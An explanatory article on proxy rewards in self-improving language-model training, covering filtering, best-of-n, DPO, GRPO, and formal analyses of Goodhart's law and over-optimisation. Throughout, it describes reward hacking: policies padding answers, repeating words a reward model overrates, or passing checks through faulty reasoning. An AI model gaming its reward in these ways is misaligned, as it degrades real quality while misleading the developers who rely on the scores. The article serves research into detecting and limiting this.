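# Proxy rewards in self-improving language-model training and how they are over-optimised

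## Proxy rewards and the loop of generating, scoring, selecting and training

Developers first train a large language model to predict text that people wrote. In later stages, they increasingly train it on text it generated itself, using an automatic score to select which text it should learn from. The score is a proxy for the quality they want. It costs less than careful human judgement but is sometimes wrong. A model trained hard on it can keep raising the score after its answers have stopped improving, which researchers call over-optimisation.

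In one round of training, a developer might take a prompt, such as a request to explain vaccines to a ten-year-old, and sample eight answers from the model. A language model, possibly the same one, then grades each answer out of five, and the developer pairs the highest-graded answer with the lowest-graded one. After repeating these steps for several thousand other prompts, the developer adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-graded ones more probable and answers like the low-graded ones less probable. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran three such rounds on Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with the model grading its own answers.

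Each round has four steps: generate, score, select and train. The newly trained model then writes the answers for the next round. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), counts such a loop as self-improvement if it runs without continuing human annotation and each round builds on the output of earlier ones. Under this definition, the scores may come from a separate model or a program rather than from the model being trained.

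### Why the true reward is missing

The most common obstacle to training on true quality is money. A round with 10,000 prompts and eight answers to each produces 80,000 answers to grade. The next round adds another 80,000, because the model has changed and its old answers no longer represent it. Even researchers who only want to measure over-optimisation face this expense. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that estimating human preferences accurately takes many labels, especially when the effects are small. Experts cost more than ordinary raters, and there are fewer of them.

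For many tasks, developers could not score answers directly however much money they spent. For example, nobody has a formula for a good chatbot answer. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even human ratings are a proxy, because contractors rate answers in a controlled setting and developers hope that the ratings match what users will want.

For other problems, human graders cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Yang and colleagues argue that where models approach or pass human ability, human feedback may carry too little information to improve them further. Yuan and colleagues give a similar reason for having the model grade itself, since a grader trained on human preferences may be limited by human performance. This is a fair reason to look for another source of reward, but that source could still be wrong, and its errors are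 hardest to find on these problems.

### Policies, rewards and distance

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. In its terms, the model is a *policy* because it assigns these probabilities, and each response is an action. The *ground-truth reward* is the quality the developer wants in a response, and the *proxy reward* is the computable score that training uses instead.

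*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the ground-truth reward minus the proxy reward. The size of the gap matters less than its effect on how answers are ranked. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so training on it does no harm. Training becomes harmful when the proxy ranks a worse answer above a better one, which is the paper's definition of a misspecified reward.

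Without the ground truth, it is hard to show that a proxy has diverged from it. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large, fixed scoring model in place of humans to label the comparisons on which smaller proxies were trained. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the large model's score alongside. An evaluator kept out of the policy's training in this way supplies a *gold reward*. This makes the gap easy to measure, but the gold reward is only defined to be the truth, so a policy could score well on it and still disappoint people.

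Researchers also need a measure of how far training has moved the policy. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*. For a prompt x, with π the trained policy and π₀ the policy before training, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Since no one can list all responses, developers estimate it by sampling from the trained policy and averaging the difference in log-probability. The unit is the nat. If the starting policy answered a yes-or-no question with even odds and the trained one answers "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Identical policies give zero. The figure grows large when the trained policy often writes things that the starting policy almost never wrote, so developers commonly subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy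 near its starting point.

KL divergence is only a rough guide. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can move far in directions unrelated to the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially.

### From comparisons and scores to training

A *reward model* is a network, usually a language model with a small extra layer, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Its training data are comparisons: for each prompt, a person marks one of two responses as better. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to analyse such comparisons, turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two responses into a probability:

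P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln P over the pairs. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own. The formula also doesn't include the reason for a preference. If raters tended to prefer longer answers, length will raise the score, whether they liked the length itself or the thoroughness that came with it.

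Training a policy on the scores of such a model is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeek-Math model, is a widely used algorithm for this and also works with other kinds of score. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the version for questions with checkable answers, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer receives +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes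 the words in answers with positive values more probable and those in answers with negative values less probable, with a cap that discourages large single updates. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update.

Training compares each answer only with the policy's other answers. Under a graded score, it reinforces any answer that beats the group average, even if the whole group is poor. A fault that all eight answers share to the same degree therefore doesn't affect which of them are reinforced.

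*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) works without a separate reward model. It takes *preference pairs*, each made of a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. It measures both probabilities against a reference policy, usually the model at the start of training. If an automatic score decided which response in each pair was chosen, DPO still depends on a proxy reward through those labels. *Best-of-n sampling* is simpler. It only draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

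Learned reward models are one source of proxy rewards. Another is the *judge*, a language model prompted or trained to grade responses. It can grade whole responses or, as in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), single steps of a mathematical argument. Some judges use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and mark each criterion as met or unmet. Developers can also use the policy's own agreement or confidence. For instance, they can reward the answer that most of the policy's samples share, or use the log-probability of a response as its reward, as *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) does. The last source is the *verifier*, a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer, such as an answer checker or a suite of software tests.

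Wang and colleagues group reward models, AI judges and verifiers together because each reduces the many aspects of quality to a number or a yes-or-no verdict, and so gives the same score to responses of different quality. This seems true even of the strictest verifiers, since one that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess.

### Over-optimisation, overfitting and reward hacking

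Over-optimisation begins when a rising proxy reward stops raising true quality or starts to lower it. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Lambert distinguishes the two by what the scores measure. In overfitting, the training and test scores measure the same task on different data. In over-optimisation, the policy has improved at the proxy on both old and new prompts, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of true quality.

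Suppose the grader of the vaccine explanations gives high marks to long, confident answers. After training, the policy's grades on fresh prompts are as high as they were in training, but the children understand less than they did before. Testing on held-out prompts, the standard protection against overfitting, does not reveal this problem if the same grader scores the test. Overfitting can still contribute to over-optimisation, because a reward model that has overfitted its comparisons is a worse proxy, with more errors for the policy to exploit.

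*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, such as the padding in the example. Lambert describes a policy that repeats rare words because a quirk of the reward model's training raises their score. Hacking can start before over-optimisation does, since a policy may pad some answers while its average quality is still rising. Usage of the terms is not settled. Wang and colleagues list over-optimisation among the synonyms or closely related terms for reward hacking, and they cite a narrower formal definition under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward.

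The general pattern is older than language models. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, usually choosing the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that such regularities tend to fail under pressure applied "for control purposes". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies his paper *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. In a later account, reposted on a central banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a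 target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The law is a reason to expect trouble in training, but it does not indicate when the trouble will come or how large it will be, so researchers have had to run experiments to find out.

### What repetition adds

The policy that generates the first round's candidate answers has never trained on the score, but the one that generates the second round's has. If padding appears in 20% of answers at the start and each round doubles the odds of it, the share rises to 33%, 50% and then 67% over three rounds. A typical group of eight then contains about five padded answers, which leaves fewer plain ones to select from.

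Repeating the loop can also hide how much the policy has changed. The method in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of every round, so each round can show a small KL divergence while the policy ends up far from the initial model.

A fixed scorer goes out of date as the policy improves. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model learns from the initial policy's outputs, which mostly deserve low rewards, so its scores become unreliable for the better outputs that the improved policy produces. The established remedy is *iterated RLHF*, in which people compare outputs from the new policy, the developer retrains the reward model on those comparisons, and the policy trains again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that over-optimisation tends to shrink over successive rounds, though the gains shrink too. Iterated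 RLHF also needs new human labels, which a self-improving loop does without.

Yuan and colleagues instead used the same model to write answers and grade them, so each round of training updated the grader along with the policy. They found that the grading improved as well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that the method did not train the judging directly, and that a judge that stagnates stops giving useful feedback and invites reward hacking. A successor called Meta-Rewarding therefore also has the model grade its own gradings and trains it on the results.

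Wang and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may develop the same blind spots. Both concerns can be valid, since a fixed evaluator still falls behind the policy as the policy changes. If the policy and evaluator share weights, they may never disagree in a way that reveals their shared mistakes.

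## How scores are turned into training data and preference pairs

The main methods of training a model on scored answers differ in how much of the score they keep. Filtering keeps only whether each answer passed. Best-of-n sampling keeps only which answer scored highest, and a preference pair keeps the order of two answers. Reinforcement learning uses the numerical scores themselves.

### Filtering

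Filtering takes a set of questions and keeps the worked solutions that pass a check. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early version for language models in *STaR*. They showed GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, about ten worked examples and asked it to reason through each training question before answering. They kept the reasoning whenever the final answer matched the answer key, fine-tuned the original model on what they had kept, and used the new model to produce the next set. In a step they called rationalisation, they gave the model the correct answer to each question it had got wrong, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the hint from the training example. On CommonsenseQA, a five-way multiple-choice test about everyday life, the method reached 72.5%, against 60.0% for the same model trained to answer without reasoning.

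Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a similar loop, ReST-EM, to Google's larger PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem, and kept those that reached the right answer or passed the tests. They capped these at ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the data. The largest model gained about six percentage points on each type of problem.

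Accuracy on the training problems rose with every round of training, but test accuracy in mathematics improved little after the first round, and test accuracy in programming fell in the second. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since they had only 2,342 programming problems to train on.

Checking only the final answer can let faulty reasoning through. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of five-option questions and guesses on the rest. A fifth of its guesses are right, so 52% of its solutions pass, 40% through sound reasoning and 12% by luck. The filter has cut the share of unsound solutions from 60% to 23%. On harder questions, where the model reasons soundly only 5% of the time, 79% of the solutions that pass are lucky guesses. Sampling more answers per question makes a lucky pass more likely. Eight independent guesses at a five-option question include at least one right answer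 83% of the time.

Zelikman and colleagues found that some of their model's solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Some of these only asserted that the chosen option had the property the question asked for. Sampling with more randomness produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the model's written working became meaningless, so Zelikman's team preferred rationalisation. Singh and colleagues decided against rationalisation because it greatly increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning in their early experiments. The two teams used very different models and tasks, so neither result settles which method is safer.

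### Best-of-n and how far it moves the policy

Filtering answers by score requires a threshold, but many scores have no natural one. Best-of-n sampling doesn't need a threshold because it keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, whatever its score. In best-of-n distillation, the developer fine-tunes the policy on these top-scoring answers so that a single sample from the new policy resembles the best of n from the old one. Every prompt contributes a training example, even if all n answers to it are bad.

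The distance from the starting policy to the best-of-n distribution has a simple formula. Give each answer a percentile u, the share of the starting policy's answers that score lower. A random answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile, so u has density 1 between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below u only if all n answers do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two densities:

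KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.7 nats, so best-of-n needs many samples to move the policy far. The formula assumes that no two answers tie and that no single answer has a large probability. Otherwise it gives an upper limit.

If a filter passes a fraction p of answers, the corresponding distance is ln(1/p). The filter moves the policy 1.39 nats on a prompt if a quarter of the answers pass, and 4.16 nats if one in 64 passes.

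Neither formula depends on the quality of the score. An arbitrary ranking of answers would move the policy as far as a perfect one, so the KL divergence measures how strongly a developer has selected, not whether the selection helped.

### Preference pairs

DPO minimises the average over all pairs of

L = −ln σ( β · [ ln(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ),

where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one, π₀ the reference policy and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant β sets how strongly the loss holds the policy to the reference. At the start the two policies are equal, the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. It falls as the policy makes the chosen response relatively more probable, and each pair's pull on the weights shrinks as it does so.

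The proxy score determines which response is y⁺ and which is y⁻, but it does not appear in the loss, so a pair whose scores differ by 0.1 counts as much as one whose scores differ by three points.

In an invented example, a proxy scores eight answers to a request to explain vaccines to a ten-year-old. It scores seven of them exactly right. The eighth, H, is the worst because it says vaccines cure people who are already ill, but it is long and confident, so the proxy gives it a high score.

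| Answer | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| B | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| D | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| E | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| F | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| G | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| H | 1.5 | 4.6 |

The usual rule chooses the response with the highest score and rejects the one with the lowest. With correct scores, it would choose A and reject H. Here, one wrong score out of eight makes it choose H and reject G, so the pair trains the model to prefer a worse response to a better one.

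Under random pairing, the developer draws one of the 28 possible pairs and orders it by proxy score. H appears in seven of them, all in the wrong order, so the chance of a bad example is 25%. A margin filter keeps only pairs whose scores differ by some minimum, on the theory that close scores are unreliable. A minimum of 1.5 points leaves eight pairs, and four of them rank H above a better answer. The filter protects against small errors spread over all the answers, which mostly flip close pairs, but it makes a single large error affect a larger share of the pairs.

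The opposite error, scoring a good answer too low, puts that answer on the rejected side. If the proxy had scored H correctly but given A only 1.0 because it was short, the rule would have chosen B and rejected A, the best of the eight.

Preference pairs, like filters, can reward correct answers that come with faulty reasoning. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trained a model to assess actions in a graphical interface from images taken before and after each action. It paired responses that reached the correct verdict with responses that didn't, without scoring the explanations. DPO raises the probability of the whole chosen response, including its explanation. *CoME* (2026) describes a stricter rule that can reject a response if it reaches the right answer through invalid steps, but this requires a score for the steps, which is another proxy.

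### Which half of the pair matters

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. They varied the rejected responses while holding the chosen ones fixed and saw little change, whereas better chosen responses consistently improved the policy. Their theory gives a reason. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π₊ and π₋, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

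π₀(y|x) · ( π₊(y|x) / π₋(y|x) )^(1/β).

Suppose the chosen response is the best of eight samples and the rejected one is a separate random sample from the reference policy. At β = 1, the formula gives exactly the best-of-eight distribution, which has a KL divergence of 1.20 nats from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, a common setting, it gives the best-of-71 distribution, with a divergence of 3.28 nats. Training normally stops short of this optimum, but DPO can move a policy much further from the reference than the selection that produced its data. If that selection used the proxy, DPO pushes the policy towards higher proxy scores.

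*Rethinking DPO* (2025) puts more weight on the rejected response. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the pair, which nobody has scored.

The most detailed experiment on choosing the rejected response comes from Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They scored answers with a learned reward model, trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers to 805 instructions. At first they paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. As they raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200, performance fluctuated or fell. They then drew 200 samples per prompt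 and picked out seven points in the distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings of these points.

The best results usually came from pairing a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean score with a rejected answer two below it. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 model trained on these pairs won 48.2% of comparisons after a correction for length, about three points more than with the usual rule. It won 34.6% when the rejected answer was only one standard deviation below the chosen one. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss but not the best performance, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. A plausible explanation is that the worst of 200 answers is often so bad that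 the model learns little from avoiding it.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues also say that DPO has nothing to learn from when the chosen and rejected responses are too alike, which fits the poor result for close pairs. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, once the gap was wide enough, the choice of rejected answer changed performance by a few points. They recommend using the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. With this method, performance rose with the number of samples, up to a point. But a language model judged performance too, so the experiment can't show whether people would have agreed with its judgements.

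A developer can also use a rule to decide which pairs to send to the judge. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in online DPO, where the current policy writes new responses throughout training. One method picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, and then the pairs with the largest difference in the policy's implicit reward. The other picked pairs at random. With the same number of labels, the first method did not consistently achieve a higher win rate than random selection, and each cycle of labelling and updating took about 20 times as long.

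The elaborate method did help in one unstable case, when Gemma-2B, a small Google model, was trained on a harmlessness task. Random selection sometimes badly damaged the model there, with an average loss of about 10 points on standard benchmarks under two of the judges and wide variation between runs. The elaborate method kept the loss below half a point. Oh and colleagues tested only one such method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their result doesn't contradict that of Xiao and colleagues, who scored every answer before forming pairs.

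### Direct reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning skips the intermediate dataset, and every score weights an update. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* compares training methods by the coefficient that multiplies each response's contribution to the gradient. In filtering, the coefficient is 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty it is

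r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

so a response with twice the reward pushes twice as hard, until the policy has moved far enough for the penalty to cancel the reward.

GRPO compares each score with the group's average. Among the eight vaccine answers, H would have received −1.56 with correct scores, but with the proxy's scores it receives +1.52, the largest value in the group. A, B and C still receive positive values, so good answers gain probability too, whereas the highest-against-lowest pair raised only H. H's wrong score also raises the average, which turns D and E from slightly positive to negative, so this one error changes the direction of three updates.

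The final policy, which maximises the reward minus the KL penalty, gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so a smaller β amplifies errors in the reward. Because the proxy overrates H by 3.1 points, the final policy gives H about 22 times the weight it should have relative to the other answers at β = 1, and nearly 500 times at β = 0.5.

Developers often combine these methods. *Ada-RS* (2026) uses rewards to randomly discard some candidates before a reinforcement-learning update, and to accept preference pairs in the same way before DPO. The DPO experiments in *BEACON* (2025) excluded any prompt whose responses all had the same score, since equal scores provide no ranking to learn from.

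### When selection can add information

STaR and ReST-EM used answer keys and software tests, which brought outside information into training. When a model checks its own answers, it gets no such information, so it is less obvious why training on the answers it accepts should help.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a condition. Let f be the model that generates answers, g the model that checks them, and J the average true quality. The *generation–verification gap* is

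gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f),

which is the improvement from selection alone, before any training. For a single prompt, this equals the covariance between an answer's weight and its true quality, divided by the average weight. Filtering therefore helps if the checker accepts good answers more often than bad ones, even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 57% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 17 points. If it accepts both at the same rate, the gap is zero and filtering only shrinks the dataset.

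Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers per question from several families of open models and having a model check each one. With nearly every method of checking, the smallest models had no positive gap on mathematics problems. On trivia questions, all the models had gaps below one point, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. This is presumably because checking a fact requires the same knowledge as stating it. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained from filtering. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of them, and filtering added 17 points.

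When they repeated the loop on school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. They also found a reason to distrust benchmark gains: fine-tuning had taught two of the models the required answer format, which raised their accuracy after the first round by more than the gap could explain.

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested how much a model can gain from checking its own solutions without an answer key. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, write n solutions to each question in mathematics, science and programming. The model then checked each solution in three ways. It guessed the question from the solution and compared the guess with the original, looked for factual and logical errors, and judged whether the solution was completely correct. It ran each check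 v times. For each question, Lee and Liang trained the model on the first solution that passed every check every time.

This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over two held-out tests in each subject. The paper's headline gain of 16.7 points in mathematics is the sum of the gains on the two tests.

| Candidates (n) | Repeats of each check (v) | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
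|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | +3.2 | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| 1 | 3 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +4.1 |
| 1 | 5 | +1.5 | +2.6 | +4.0 |
| 4 | 1 | +3.2 | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 3 | +4.4 | +6.6 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 5 | +3.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| 8 | 1 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
| 8 | 3 | +4.1 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| 8 | 5 | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |

Combining many candidates with strict checks gave the best results in mathematics and programming and the second-best in science. The other results are irregular. In programming, one candidate with three repeats did almost as well as eight candidates with five repeats. Training on unfiltered solutions already helped in mathematics and science, so the filter accounts for only part of the gain there. Each mathematics test has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two between rows may be noise.

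The design of the checks mattered as well as their number. With eight candidates and five repeats, asking only whether the solution was correct produced a gain of 4.9 points in mathematics, compared with 8.4 for the three-part check. Training on every accepted solution instead of the first also reduced the gain to 4.9. Stricter checking has limits because the same model gives all 15 verdicts, and a solution with an error it can't recognise may pass them all. If the verdicts were independent, a wrong solution with a 70% chance of passing each one would pass all 15 only about 0.5% of the time.

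### Better selection or new ability

Lee and Liang also tried generating and checking candidates when answering, without training the model. This scored 68.0% on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, using up to 168 model calls per problem. The trained model scored 69.3% with one call per problem. The similar scores suggest that training mostly taught the model to give, on its first attempt, the answer it would otherwise have found by sampling and checking.

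Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, tested this idea more directly. They put three open models through several rounds of fine-tuning on correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or both in alternation. Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds and then levelled off. For one model, Mistral-7B, they took the test problems it solved after training but had missed before, and sampled up to 64 answers to each from the earlier version. For nearly all of these problems, at least one of the sampled answers was correct. They concluded that the training had mainly improved the model's selection among answers it could already produce, and had hardly taught it to solve new problems.

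The multiple-choice evidence is weak because 64 random guesses at a five-way question almost always include the right option. The mathematics and programming problems are better evidence because lucky guesses are rarer. Singh and colleagues' results are somewhat more favourable to self-training. For every number of samples they tried, the largest PaLM 2 model was more likely to produce at least one correct solution after ReST-EM than before, although the improvement was usually greatest with a single sample.

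Wu and colleagues named their finding self-improvement reversal because other abilities declined as accuracy rose. The models' answers became less varied in wording, in meaning and in the equations they used. Models trained on school mathematics problems with two of the three methods also did worse on algebra problems from a harder test. Song and colleagues saw a related loss of variety. Over successive rounds, their model became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. They suggest that the model failed to recognise some rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones instead.

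## Why choosing by an imperfect score also chooses its errors

A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring answers keeps some because they are good and others because their scores are too high. The proportion of each depends on how selective the developer is and what the score's errors are like.

### Independent noise

In the simplest model, an answer's proxy score X̂ is its true quality X plus an error Z, where X and Z are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues give the expected true quality of an answer whose proxy score is x̂:

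E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. If quality and error both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the fraction is one half, so on average half of any high score is error. The answer with the highest score out of 100 has an expected score of about 3.5 but an expected true quality of only about 1.8. For the best of 10,000, the figures are about 5.4 and 2.7. Choosing by an error-free score would give expected qualities of about 2.5 and 3.9 respectively.

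Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect *regressional* Goodhart and argue that no inexact measure can avoid it. A developer can correct the forecast by halving every score, but the same answer still ranks first. Correction helps more when the errors follow a known pattern. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, gives the example of an error that is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. An answer that scores 11 then almost certainly has a quality of 1, and one that scores −8 has a quality of 2, so the developer can rank the answers almost perfectly.

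Noise also makes the score less informative among high-scoring answers. In the equal-variance example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all answers but about 0.23 among those that score above 5. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that this correlation tends to zero as the threshold rises, even though average quality keeps rising. The paper calls this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

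True quality never falls in this model, however hard the developer selects. Letting the error depend on quality doesn't change that, as long as both remain jointly normal. If quality has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for the expected quality of answers scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The fraction is the same at every threshold, so if it is positive, harder selection always helps. If it is negative, the proxy was misleading from the start. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward rise and then fall, so something else must have caused the fall.

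### Rare but very large errors

Suppose a different score is exactly right for 999 answers in 1,000. On the remaining one, it adds a random bonus of 100 to 1,000 points, whatever the answer's quality. This table compares the expected true quality of the highest-scoring answer under the two kinds of error.

| Answers sampled | Noise of variance 1 on every answer | Rare large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
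| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With up to 100 samples, the score with rare errors gives better results. With 10,000, at least one answer has almost certainly received the bonus, and the highest-scoring answer is no better than one picked at random. A developer who had tried only 100 samples or fewer would not have seen this failure.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the expected quality of answers scoring above a threshold returns to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score nearly always comes from one extreme error. If instead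 the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit as the threshold rises.

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, but this may not prevent the heavy-tailed failure. Suppose that a share 1/t³ of the starting policy's answers score above t, and that a new policy gives those answers a total probability of 10/t. This adds at least 10 points to the expected reward. The new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and only 0.002 nats at t = 100,000. As t grows, reward hacks become rarer but score higher. With a light tail, where the share above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same change gives a divergence of about 10 nats however large t is.

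Kwa and colleagues show that under any heavy-tailed reward, some policies have arbitrarily high expected reward and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the starting one. Training may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together. They also prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the quality of the optimal policy without limit. Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but it can distort tasks in which very large rewards are real, such as trading shares for profit.

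Measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest that heavy tails are not the usual problem. They scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores were close to a normal distribution. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have been 13 nats from Llama and gained less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could have missed larger errors. Kwa and colleagues think the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from a dependence between error and quality, though they don't rule out heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models.

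### Errors that depend on the answer

Choosing answers by score can fail badly even when the score's errors average zero and are light-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the score is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go to middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, and the developer passes over much better ones.

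*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. When errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, the expected quality of the highest scorers only returns to the average. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which worse answers tend to have larger errors, and there the expected quality of the highest scorers falls towards the lowest possible value. It falls faster in this case when the error has a lighter tail, so the shape of the tail alone does not determine how bad the outcome is.

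Manheim and Garrabrant's other three categories describe how such dependence can arise. In *extremal* Goodhart, the relation between score and quality holds over the usual range of answers and fails outside it. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons used to train a reward model, the model may score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. The reward model may have learned too simple a relation from a narrow range of answers, or the relation itself may change outside that range, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

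*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the optimiser's own actions remove the reason a measure correlates with the goal. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer adds no information. Training can teach the policy to pad. Best-of-n sampling is less exposed to this problem because it only picks among the starting policy's answers, in which length and information are still correlated. More comparisons between very long answers would help with the extremal length error, but correcting the causal one requires comparisons between answers that differ in length but not in content.

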